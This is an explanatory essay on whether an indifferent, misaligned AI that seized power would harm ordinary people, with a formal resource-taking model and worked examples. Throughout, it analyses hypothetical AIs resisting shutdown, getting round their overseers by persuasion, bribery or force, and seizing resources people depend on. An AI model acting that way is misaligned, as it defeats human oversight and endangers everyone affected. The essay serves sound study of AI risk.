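# Would AI systems harm people who do not stand in their way?

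## What it means for harm to be targeted or incidental

Since the 2000s, some researchers have argued that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could come to pursue goals its makers never intended, and could seize power while pursuing them. Most of the debate is about whether this could happen and how to prevent it, but there is a narrower dispute about what it would mean for ordinary people. Some expect such an AI to fight governments, AI companies and anyone else able to stop it, and to ignore everyone else. Others expect everyone else to suffer too, even if the AI has no objection to them.

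Some people argue that an AI with its own goals would act only against those who obstruct it, so most people have little to fear. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, met this view so often that he wrote a reply, *But why would the AI kill us?*. The people he answers accept that the AI may have no affection for them, but ask why it would go out of its way to kill them when it could leave them alone and mine asteroids. Everyday experience gives this view some support, since an ambitious politician works against rivals and critics but has no quarrel with a retired teacher in a distant province.

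The dispute mixes the question of whether an AI would mean to harm ordinary people with the question of whether they would be harmed. An AI that did not mean to harm them could still do so, because people suffer a great deal of harm that nobody intended.

### Three kinds of harm

Targeted harm falls on people because of who they are or what they might do. For example, a firm might break into a competitor's computers and delete its designs the week before both bid for a contract. For an AI, the obvious target is a person who could switch it off.

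When harm is a means, it falls on people because they have something useful. Bank robbers who steal a stranger's car for the getaway have nothing against the owner, and any other car would have done. An AI might similarly have a use for someone's online accounts, computer, labour or trust.

Incidental harm is a by-product of an action, not its aim or its means. For example, a government dams a river for electricity, and the reservoir floods a village upstream. The government gains nothing from the loss of the village. If nobody had lived in the valley, it would have built the same dam more cheaply, with no one to resettle.

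A quick way to tell which kind of harm it is is to imagine that the victim was absent. If the competitor leaves the market, the firm has no motive for the break-in. If the car's owner had walked to work that day, the robbers would have needed another car. If the villagers had never existed, the dam would be no different. Moral philosophers use the distinction between means and side effects to judge how wrong an act is, but in the dispute about AI it helps predict who gets hurt.

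An AI lacks the usual motive to target a person who does not oppose it, but that person is no less exposed to other kinds of harm. The car's owner did not oppose the robbers, and the villagers may have voted for the government that built the dam.

A single AI could do more than one kind of harm. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists several reasons people might die. One is that mass killing could help an AI win or keep power, which would be targeted harm. Another is industrial expansion, meaning very fast growth of AI-run factories, power plants and computers, on Earth and later in space, which could destroy the conditions people live in without anyone aiming at them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates harm as a means on the largest scale with a story about an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives every living person tumours so that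 it can run its trials. Nobody in the story resisted the AI, which harmed people because it could use their bodies. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) quotes the story in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* to dispute it, since he doubts that a highly capable system would read its instructions so crudely, but it still illustrates this kind of harm well.

### Goals, misalignment and takeover

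In this literature, words such as "goal" and "aim" describe a system's behaviour and do not imply consciousness or ill will. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, compares a goal-directed AI to a chess program, which "aims" for checkmate in the sense that its calculations and choices steer the game towards it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, gives a more formal definition, under which a system is goal-directed if its behaviour can be closely approximated as maximising some objective, whether programmers wrote that objective down or it emerged in training.

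An AI is misaligned when its goals, or the behaviour that flows from them, differ from what people want. Thorstad reports that Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, while Joe Carlsmith applies it to unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Definitions this broad include very small faults, such as Thorstad's example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The fault that matters for bystanders is the far larger one of an indifferent AI, whose goals give no weight, positive or negative, to what happens to people.

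The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent system could still be indifferent to people. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. There could be a highly intelligent system, in this sense, whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

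Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. He named five: survival, preservation of their present goals, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources. An agent that protects its survival and goals comes into conflict with whoever could shut it down or retrain it, while gathering resources brings it into conflict with whoever is using them now, possibly including people who have never heard of it.

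Philosophers dispute how strong the convergence is. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently remove humanity from control. He argues that the leading defences of the thesis fail to establish the third claim, which predictions of catastrophe require. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent with randomly selected desires and works out which choices decision theory would favour. He finds a bias towards preserving those desires and a bias towards leaving less to chance. He recommends no better than even odds for self-preservation, and Clark quotes that passage as a concession he has to make in his own argument.

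An AI takeover occurs when AI systems, acting against their developers' intentions, seize effectively all power. Disempowerment is a broader term for people losing control over their own lives or the direction of society, whether or not anyone dies. It is central to Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that very powerful agents with problematic objectives might by default have incentives to disempower humans. Clark describes a version in which nobody dies, but humanity lives under management and has only formal authority over the AI. A person could remain in good health after such a takeover and still have lost something, so asking whether people would be harmed is broader than asking whether they would be killed.

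### Who has power over an AI

If an AI would fight only the powerful, it matters who has power over the AI. The most direct power belongs to the override-holders, the few people who can stop, correct or retrain a system. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), meaningful human oversight requires that people can monitor AI agents in real time and override them where necessary. The override-holders include the operators who run a system, the developers who can change it, and the regulators who can order its withdrawal. Others, such as heads of government, military commanders, company directors and electricity grid managers, have indirect power because they could direct the override-holders or cut off what the system needs.

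Wealth and fame do not by themselves make someone a target. A film star with no stake in AI is a bystander, while a technician who can cut the power to a data centre is a potential target. Clark observes that the people who can override an AI are a small subset of those whose welfare it affects.

A bystander is a person who neither opposes an AI's goals nor has authority over it. A journalist who campaigns for a system's shutdown has no authority over it, but she opposes its goals and so is not a bystander. Voters are hard to classify because an electorate may have a good deal of authority over an AI company even though each voter has almost none, and the definition has no rule for how much of that collective power to assign to each voter.

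### An argument that never needed malice

The case for expecting harm from an indifferent AI goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008). His paper *The Basic AI Drives* opens with a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special precautions, he argued, the robot will resist being turned off, will try to break into other machines and copy itself, and will acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". Nobody has to program these behaviors, since the robot can't win games while it is off and may win more with more computers. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, unless someone deliberately counteracts them. His abstract concludes that a harmless goal is not enough to make a system harmless. Resisting shutdown sets the robot against its operators, but the machines it breaks into may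 belong to people who have no power to shut it down.

In an often-quoted sentence from *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He was describing an AI that can rearrange matter at the molecular scale, and he argued that it would be fatal to people unless it chose its rearrangements with specific regard to their effects on living things.

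Bostrom turned these ideas into general theses. He imagined a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as that yields more decimals. Once it expects more decimals from destroying them, its behaviour would change immediately, even though its goal had not. Bostrom argued that such an agent might infringe on human interests to acquire physical resources or to eliminate potential threats. He added in a footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." He was therefore more confident about the reason for harming people as a means than about the reason for targeting them. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He pointed out that filing a tax return helps people with a wide range of goals,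 but nobody speaks of a drive to file one.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom went further and called existential catastrophe the default outcome of creating a machine superintelligence. Gallow criticizes this passage. Meanwhile, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares had built a formal model of resource-taking. MIRI stressed in its announcement of the model, *New paper*, that indifference to people's goals is enough to create incentives to exploit people or compete with them.

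Later restatements of the argument also leave out malice, but they differ in the kind of harm they describe. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), answering Yudkowsky point by point, quotes him as calling the decision to leave a person alive an opportunity cost, that is, a gain forgone. This restates the sentence about atoms in economic terms, and it describes harm as a means, because the person is made of something useful. Soares described incidental harm in an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking shortly before his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. If AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, he said, "we tend to die as a side effect". An objection to one version may not answer the other. Proof that human bodies make poor raw material would answer the remark about atoms, but people could still die if an AI's industry ruined their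 climate or food supply.

### What a bystander would need in order to be safe

Suppose an AI really is indifferent. A person would be safe from it only by meeting four conditions together.

1. The person is no threat. This is more demanding than not opposing the AI, because it covers what the person might do later, or might help others to do.
2. The person has nothing useful. Money, passwords, a computer, land, a skill and the trust of a well-placed friend all count as useful, at least where they are worth more to the AI than the trouble of getting them. In Russell's story a living body is enough.
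3. The person lives outside the reach of side effects. Distance protects people from a poisoned river. It gives no protection from a change in the atmosphere.
4. The person does not depend on something that rivals compete for, such as electricity, farmland or water.

The fourth condition can fail even if every AI would have been happy to leave people alone. Two armies camped in the same valley will both take grain from its farmers, and a commander who refuses to may lose to one who doesn't. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who commented at length on *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks this kind of conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

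People would differ in which of these conditions they meet. A subsistence farmer far from any data centre threatens no AI and owns little that one could use, yet depends on the weather more than almost anyone. An office worker in a rich city is better protected from a bad harvest, but has a bank account, a laptop and a login to an employer's network that an AI could use. How easily people meet the conditions also changes as AI systems become more capable. An AI that can do every kind of work has less use for human labour or human trust, which makes the second condition easier to meet in that respect. But its industry may reach much further, which would make the third harder to meet.

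All of this assumes that the AI is completely indifferent to people's survival. An AI that gave their survival even a very small positive weight, whether for its own sake or because someone rewards it, might spare a person who fails every condition, if it had to give up little enough to do so. Christiano thinks the disagreement really depends on whether AIs would have such concern, because he expects they would have to give up very little. Soares limits his post to truly indifferent AIs, but adds that he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it the goals people intend.

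## The case that AI systems would leave most people alone

The view that ordinary people have little to fear requires only that AIs have no reason to trouble them, even if AIs don't care about them at all. There are three separate arguments that AIs would have no such reason: they may find people uninteresting, they may need different resources than people do, or they may have to push aside only the few people who control them.

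### AIs that care mostly about each other

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber helped develop long short-term memory, a neural network design that became widely used for speech recognition and translation. He has said for years that advanced AIs will not care much about people. Teslarati reported his view under the headline "AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence."

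He explained why in an interview with BCG, a consulting firm. He said that beings are mostly interested in others like themselves, because they can collaborate or compete with them. Politicians follow other politicians, and frogs care about other frogs. Superintelligent AIs would likewise be interested in other superintelligent AIs, and "not so much in frogs and humans and ants". People do not kill ants just because people are smarter, and ants still far outnumber people.

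His other reason is that most resources are not on Earth. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports a keynote in which he predicted that AIs would notice how little of the available matter and energy lies in the "thin film of biosphere" and would expand to places where humans cannot follow. The expansion would start this century and cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, 2024) gives the same forecast in more detail. AIs that set their own goals, as babies and scientists do, would go into space to build more robots, bigger AIs and factories that copy themselves. He expected the near future to remain centred on humans, partly because companies want to sell AI and people buy what they think is good for them. Later, people would keep inventing "luxury jobs" such as video blogging, which are not needed for survival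 and mostly involve dealing with other people. According to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026), he was still talking about self-replicating machines in May 2026, and suggested that humanity may be the beginning of the evolution of intelligence.

In *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, Oliver Kornetzke (2026) similarly asks why a machine would risk fighting more than eight billion "territorial primates" over one planet when nearly everything else within its reach is empty. He adds that anyone who imagines an AI clever enough to defeat every government should also imagine it clever enough to find ways round the conflict. This is a fair objection to arguments that jump straight from great intelligence to extermination, but it shows only that the AI might have a peaceful option, not that it would choose it.

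Schmidhuber's earlier statements are much less reassuring. In 2011, in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he put the probability that badly made AI would wipe people out at "Low for the next few months." He expected users to give self-improving AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones. The laws of physics and the supply of physical resources would then determine which of these AIs multiplied and dominated. Nothing in that account gives the dominant AIs a reason to leave Earth. An AI that left nearby resources alone because people were using them would be at a disadvantage against one that took them. Schmidhuber's later account still includes intense competition among AIs with varied goals, according to the episode description of Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), which also mentions his view that superintelligent AIs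 would want to protect life.

That last claim introduces a different reason for optimism: curiosity. In his 2024 talk, Schmidhuber said that future AI scientists would be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation. But in *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that AIs would be fascinated by life at first and would lose interest once they understood it, as anyone does. If curiosity protects people, that protection may end when the AI has learned enough. And if people are safe only when AIs have no interest in them, the curious period is the dangerous one, just as biologists fascinated by ants capture them for study. Kornetzke likens destroying the biosphere to burning the only copy of a library that took four billion years to write. But an AI could record every genome and ecosystem in as much detail as it wanted, and then have no further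 use for the biosphere itself.

The comparison with ants is a good answer to the fear that a cleverer being will hunt down a less clever one, but it offers less comfort about incidental harm. Ants are numerous worldwide, but that does not help a nest that lies where a builder pours a foundation. And unlike ants, which cannot build a competitor to humanity, people who have built one advanced AI can build another. If Schmidhuber's rule is right and beings take an interest in possible competitors, an AI has a reason to take an interest in at least some humans.

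An AI that could expand into space might still not leave people alone, because it could use both Earth and space. It would also have to start expanding from Earth, where the first factories and rockets would be.

### Different habitats

Under Schmidhuber's rule, AIs and people would compete only to the extent that they want the same things. In his essay *Singularity and the anthropocentric bias*, Zeljko Svedic compares the temperature, pressure, land and energy of human and computer habitats, and infers that the two have little cause for conflict. The idea is familiar from ecology, where two species that eat different food in different places can share an island for a very long time.

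People and computers do need many different things. People need a fairly narrow range of temperatures, while the main difficulty with computers is removing the heat they produce, so a place too cold for a village may suit a computer well. People need air at close to sea-level pressure. Electronics can work in a vacuum, as they do in satellites, although cooling is harder there because no air carries the heat away. People need food and want fertile soil and a mild climate nearby, whereas computers run on electricity and have no use for soil.

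But this compares a human body with a machine and leaves out the infrastructure that both depend on. A modern city needs electricity for its water pumps, hospitals, refrigerators and, in many places, its heating. A large group of computers needs a building, roads, power lines and a way to carry off heat. With this infrastructure included, the two habitats overlap a good deal.

Electricity is the clearest example of a resource that both AI systems and people need. A data centre and a town on the same grid draw on the same power stations, so in a shortage one can have more only if the other has less. They also compete for land, because the cheapest sites tend to be flat and close to existing roads and power lines, where people also build houses and farm, although a computer could in principle run in a desert. Solar panels take up land and sunlight that crops could use. Many data centres cool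 themselves by evaporating water, and the cheapest supply may be the one that a nearby town drinks.

Svedic's comparison is also better evidence of where machines could operate than of where they would choose to. An AI that could work on the Moon might still prefer Earth for as long as Earth had the better supply of factories, spare parts and power. The argument is therefore strongest for a distant future in which machines can build everything they need in places where people cannot live, and it is much less reassuring about the period before that.

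Having different needs from people would remove one motive for AI systems to take things from them, but it would also remove a motive to keep the planet fit to live on. Groups that need the same thing may fight over it, but they also have a reason to keep it in good condition, as rival fishing villages do with a shared lake. A machine that does not breathe or eat has no stake of its own in clean air or good harvests.

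### Few people hold the power

The argument about power is a reconstruction, not any one author's. It supposes that an AI wants freedom of action, and that only the people who can override it, and those who direct them, can deny it that. If the AI got around those people by persuasion, bribery or force, it would have what it wanted. Attacking everyone else would take effort and gain it nothing. It would also make enemies of people who had been willing to ignore the AI, some of whom might have AI systems of their own to fight back with.

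On this view, an AI takeover would change little for most people, who already have very little say in how their country is run and even less in how an AI company is run. When one company buys another and replaces the board, a cashier in one of its shops may notice only a new logo. After a takeover, most people would have new rulers whom they had not chosen and could not remove, but many already live under such rulers.

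Kornetzke comes close to parts of this argument. He lists things an AI could do about people who threaten to shut it down, such as negotiating with them, deterring them or making itself indispensable. He also asks why it would exterminate people caught inside bad political and economic systems when it could help redesign those systems. But he hopes for an AI that improves ordinary people's lives, while the argument about power only requires one that has no reason to deal with them.

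The argument is right that people who stand in an AI's way face more risk than people who don't. An AI with limited time and force would do better to use them against a data centre's operators than against a village that has never heard of the data centre. The argument is strongest for a country under a cruel dictator, where the subjects might not mind an AI displacing the dictator.

The comparison with the cashier also shows a weakness in this argument. The new board keeps her because somebody has to work the till, and if it finds a machine that does the job for less, her lack of influence will not protect her. Human rulers have nearly always needed other people to grow food, pay taxes and serve in armies. They also breathe the same air as their subjects and have children who will inherit the same land. These needs and shared interests have given powerless people some protection even under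 bad governments. An AI might have neither, so most people could lose that protection after a takeover, even if they had just as little power before it.

The argument also assumes that the few people who could obstruct an AI are easy to distinguish from everyone else, and will stay that way. If ordinary people could join or replace them, the AI might have a reason to treat many more people as potential obstacles.

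### What AI power would take from people

All three arguments assume that AIs could become very powerful without most people losing much. The philosopher Adam Bales examines whether they could in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He assumes that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power, with goals that include no respect for human flourishing, and asks whether this would disempower people. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, but thinks the possibility deserves study.

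The answer depends on what "power" means. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing. A researcher who cures cancer gains a great deal of it because the cure makes her rich, and her patients gain some because they get their health back.

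People who worry about takeover often seem to reason that if AIs gain power, people must lose it. Bales shows that this reasoning switches between two meanings of power, the power to do things and power over others. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns the first, since money, technology and energy help with many different goals. Only the second always involves someone who is subject to it, and even that need not be harmful. Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. The fact that an AI has become powerful does not by itself show that anyone has been wronged or made worse off.

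He then separates three ways in which people could be disempowered.

- Domination means that AIs have illegitimate power over people. Bales leaves open exactly what makes power illegitimate, but one likely factor is that its holder can use it without regard to the interests of those under it.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to make a good life from day to day, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding some meaning in what they do.
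- Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

Each of these could still follow from AI power, but it takes a longer argument to show that it would. An AI might want power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Bales points out that this requires a particular level of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak AI could not control people. A very strong one might have little reason to, because it would gain little from their labour and have little to fear from their anger. He suggests that an AI might disempower people only while it passed through the zone, and leave them alone afterwards. This is one of the better arguments that AI systems would leave people alone. It also depends on whether force would serve the AI better than peaceful exchange.

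People could also lose out because of how an AI gained the power to do things, even if it never controlled them. Some ways of getting resources leave nobody worse off. A new mining technique, for example, may give everyone more metal. Other ways deprive people, either through theft or by using up the limited supply that is easy to get. An AI could also use its power to make the physical world harder for people to live in. These harms could happen outside the Goldilocks zone, because an AI can take resources from people who are neither useful nor dangerous to it.

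How much an AI system would take depends on the scope of its goals. Bales compares two stock-trading systems. One has the goal of advising, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade. It needs few resources and has no use for control over civilisation. The other has the goal of making as much money as possible, at any time and by any means. It could try to acquire everything it can, and could treat even slight human interference as a threat. However, a large number of systems with modest goals might together deprive people of what they need.

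The most radical forms of disempowerment would require extreme AI power. To incapacitate people everywhere by taking resources, AIs would have to be able and willing to seize nearly everything that people live on. To leave humanity with no influence at all, they would have to control a whole civilisation's main decisions. The case for expecting this depends on AIs that are far more capable than people at many relevant tasks, that outnumber people, and that people have voluntarily put in charge of a great deal. It also depends on at least some of them having very broad goals that humans have failed to control. Bales does not think all of these claims have to be true for the case to hold, but he finds the existing arguments for them speculative. He regards the matter as unsettled, though he says the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right in their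 assumptions.

His analysis also exposes a tension in Schmidhuber's forecast. Schmidhuber's AIs would be far above the Goldilocks zone, so they would have no need to rule anyone. But they would also spread through the galaxy to build ever bigger AIs, which is a very broad goal, and broad goals make incapacitation more likely.

### What a person left alone could still lose

A bystander could suffer some of these losses even if no AI ever attacked her, gave her an order or noticed her.

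Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Bales allows that one party can dominate another merely by being able to control them, whether or not it ever does. A tenant whose landlord may evict her at any moment, for any reason, is in a weak position even if he never does. Bales thinks it relatively clear that AIs with the power he assumes would dominate people in this way, bystanders included. He says that readers who doubt that unused power does any harm can set this form of domination aside. Active domination, in which an AI uses its power, would mostly not affect bystanders, although an AI might restrict everyone's access to a few dangerous technologies to protect itself. Governments already do something similar, and a person who never wanted such a technology might hardly notice.

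Incapacitation is the serious danger for someone who does not stand in an AI system's way. An AI that did not know this person existed could still take the electricity, farmland or water they relied on.

Disenfranchisement would be the hardest to escape, because it happens to humanity as a whole. It can also happen in a future that many people would consider good. Bales describes a case in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and have a flourishing society there, while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People would run their own society but have no say in nearly everything else. Schmidhuber predicts a very similar future and accepts that humans would have this lesser role. "We are not going to stay the crown of creation, that's clear," he said in the speech that TelecomTV reported.

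Bales leaves it somewhat open whether that should count as disempowerment, since people could still live well. He also describes another way to reach the same future, in which AIs leave Earth alone because human weapons make taking it too dangerous. People would be safe because they posed a threat to the AIs, which is nearly the opposite of what Schmidhuber has in mind.

Another reason not to mind AIs taking power is that most people already have almost no say. That may be right for an individual. A farmer under a dictatorship loses no influence over the course of civilisation when an AI replaces the dictator, because she had none. But on Bales's definition, even a dictator's whims are a form of human influence. They can change when he changes his mind or dies, or when his subjects overthrow and replace him. If AIs made those decisions and nobody could remove them, humanity as a whole would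 lose that influence, even though no single farmer ever had it.

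## Why an indifferent AI might still take what people need

Schmidhuber expects AIs to move into space because nearly all matter and energy is there. Soares agrees that it is, but argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could use resources from both Earth and space. On his argument, it would have reason to take Earth's resources too if they were worth the effort, just as a person who can do two jobs might take the lower-paid one as well if it were worth the work.

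### Taking from Earth as well as from space

The argument starts with an AI that is indifferent to all living things and could achieve more of its goals with more energy and matter. Living things store a good deal of energy, which is why animals eat them. The AI would leave them alone only if collecting that energy used more than it yielded. This would be true even if there were richer sources elsewhere, because the AI could use those too.

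Even a small gain could matter to such an AI. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that wanted as much matter as possible would lose some with every delay. Soares suggests in his post that extra energy could speed up the AI's thinking, engineering or space probes, which would let it reach a few more galaxies.

The AI could also kill people without taking anything from Earth. Soares imagines it building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun that would capture its light and leave Earth to freeze. The harm would be incidental, as it would be if the AI cleared a forest that people depend on but do not own.

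Soares also argues that an AI would have a reason to act against people even if they had nothing it could use, because they might build a rival superintelligence.

### A model with regions and resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) gave a mathematical version of the argument about resources. They wrote partly in answer to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had claimed that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. They argued that people can predict some things about a far more intelligent system, just as a beginner playing a strong chess program can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make.

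The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each in one of several states. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on its current state and that action.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. What it puts into a region determines which actions it can take there. Some actions use up resources, while others return more than the agent put in. The agent can always do nothing, which uses no resources. Besides fuel, resources include things that make new actions possible, such as a new manufacturing technique, or a rocket if the agent needs one to affect a distant region.

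The agent's utility, a number that measures how well an outcome serves its goals, is the sum of a separate utility for each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and only final states count. The agent carries out the feasible plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state the region could be in. A thriving city and bare rock then add the same amount to the total, so anything the agent does there is for the sake of other regions.

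The last ingredient is what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region where every step returns at least what the agent put into it and at least one step returns more. Their example is solar panels, which fit the definition only loosely because they take energy to make before they supply any.

The main theorem concerns a region the agent is indifferent to. Suppose the region offers a "cheap lunch", a net gain in resources that ties up nothing the agent needs elsewhere. Suppose also that these extra resources would let the agent get more utility from the other regions than it could with any plan that takes nothing from this one. Then every optimal plan takes something from the region.

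The region adds the same constant, c, to the total whatever happens to it. A plan that takes nothing from the region is therefore worth at most u + c. One plan that does take something is worth b + c, which is more, so no plan that takes nothing can be the best.

Two further theorems cover related cases. If the extra resources are useless to the agent, taking them does its goals no harm, so at least one optimal plan takes them. If the agent cares about the region, but values the difference between the region's best and worst states at no more than Δ, every optimal plan still takes something whenever b is greater than u + Δ.

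An agent can take resources from a region and still leave it fit to live in. The theorem would hold even if the agent only put one solar panel on an empty hillside. To show that the agent would strip the region, we have to apply the same reasoning to each further unit of resources, for as long as taking it adds to the agent's utility.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to one region, and the other regions together start with at least m zeros, every optimal plan burns all the bits in that region or all but one. If two bits were left, the agent could do better by burning them,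 either to make another 1 elsewhere or to avoid burning a bit elsewhere.

An agent that cares about the region does not leave it alone either. It turns as many of the region's bits as it can into 1s and burns whatever it has no better use for. This would suit people living there only if they also wanted 1s.

### What the proof assumes

The agent in the model knows exactly what each of its actions will do, so it never starts a fight it will lose. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that no real system could know this much. They claim only that a less perfect one would very likely take the same resources if it could work out how. The regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, so stripping one region never pollutes another that the agent values. The agent's utility depends only on how things end up, so theft does not in itself lower it.

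The agent loses nothing by taking longer, since it decides when to stop and only the final state counts. This matters for Soares's claim that an AI could take from both Earth and space, because a mining crew can't work in both places at once. Suppose the AI's only crew could collect fifty units of energy a day from asteroids and two from Earth. If it had just one day, it would send the crew to the asteroids, but with no deadline it could finish with the asteroids and then come to Earth. An AI that valued early results might leave Earth alone while better sites remained, unless it built a second crew.

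### An example with two regions

Suppose an AI's utility is the number of telescopes on a plateau. It starts with 10 units of energy, and each telescope takes 1 unit to build. People in the valley below depend on a forest with six stands of trees, each of which yields 3 units of energy when burned. The AI places no value on the valley itself.

If it takes 1 unit to fell and haul a stand, the AI gains 2 units per stand, or 12 for the whole forest. It can build 22 telescopes instead of 10, so it fells everything. The table shows what happens as the units needed to fell and haul a stand increase.

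| Cost per stand | Net gain per stand | Telescopes if it spares the forest | Telescopes if it fells the forest | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 22 | Fells it |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 16 | Fells it |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 4 | −1 | 10 | 4 | Spares it |

The AI would weigh the wood against everything it had to give up to get it, including whatever it used to overcome resistance. If some stands were harder to reach than others, it would fell the nearer ones and stop when it would have to give up as much for the next stand as it would gain. The remaining people would keep their trees because of the terrain, and could lose them if the AI got a better saw.

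If the AI can also collect 1,000 units from a desert, and felling takes 1 unit per stand, it can build 1,010 telescopes without the forest and 1,022 with it. The forest now adds about one per cent to the total instead of more than doubling it, but the AI still fells it. Soares makes this argument in response to the suggestion that an AI would mine asteroids instead.

If the plateau had room for only 10 telescopes, the AI would have no use for the wood. It would then have no reason either to fell the forest or to spare it, so the model would not be enough to predict what the AI would do.

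On the real Earth, Benson-Tilsen and Soares think an AI would gain more than it would lose by taking the resources people need. They cite an estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on an average square metre holds about 100 million joules. Burning all of it would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. An AI that planned to run for years would gain far more from covering the land with solar panels than from burning the living matter, but the panels would block the light that crops need.

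### Goals that are never quite finished

An AI with a modest goal might stop taking resources once it had enough. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Probably not."

The essay compares an AI's goals to human wants. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air do not stockpile oxygen. The wish to make the world better has no such limit, so a person with both wants will always want more. Similarly, an AI with complicated goals might satisfy all but one of them with the output of one nuclear power station, and still want the rest of the universe for the last one.

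An AI can still have uses for resources after it seems to have achieved its goal. Suppose its only goal is to paint a particular car red. After painting the car, it can use spare resources to become more certain that the car is red and to build defences so that nobody can paint it blue. An AI that wanted to protect something forever might even prepare for aliens who arrive millions of years from now.

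This argument depends on how safely the AI can take the extra resources. Suppose it thinks the car is 99.9999 per cent likely to stay red, and that a wall made with steel from a nearby steelworks would raise this to 99.99999 per cent. It would seize the steelworks if it could do so without risk, but not if there were a one in a thousand chance that the owners would fight back and destroy the car. An AI much stronger than everyone else could ignore this risk.

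The goal in the red car example is limited to one object in one place and needs only one coat of paint, but these limits don't end the AI's work, because threats to the car could come from anywhere and more guards might always help. A time limit works better. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, an early draft of *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. If it stopped to gather resources or improve its own mind, the milk would arrive later. Once it has delivered the milk, nothing it does can make the delivery earlier. Bales's trading adviser also has a time limit, because its goal covers only the next minute.

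Many useful jobs have no end date. An AI whose goal was to keep a household supplied with milk forever would have much the same reasons to prepare and defend as the AI with the car. A deadline decades away also leaves plenty of time to gather resources first.

Another possible remedy is an AI that settles for a good enough plan. The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that an agent could carry out any plan that passes a threshold, without looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are not sure that this would be safe, because one way to pass the threshold is to build another powerful AI that does look for the best plan.

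An AI that could be satisfied might also do a great deal of damage first. It might want a whole solar system before it stopped, and it would start on Earth. *If Anyone Builds It* compares people's position to that of chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many humans try to protect them. Humans want land and wood, and they can take the chimpanzees' forest without giving up the land they already have. The comparison shows how indifference can destroy a habitat. But people cleared the forests because billions of them each wanted a moderate amount, not because they could never have enough of one thing. Many AIs with modest goals could therefore do similar damage.

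### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, does not deny that an indifferent agent would take what it could use. As an example, he says he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He finds Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about indifferent agents plausible but not especially new. He argues that people wanted it to support a conclusion about a wide variety of agents, including those that care about humanity. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had themselves written that their theorems would seem trivial to readers who already found Omohundro's argument obvious.

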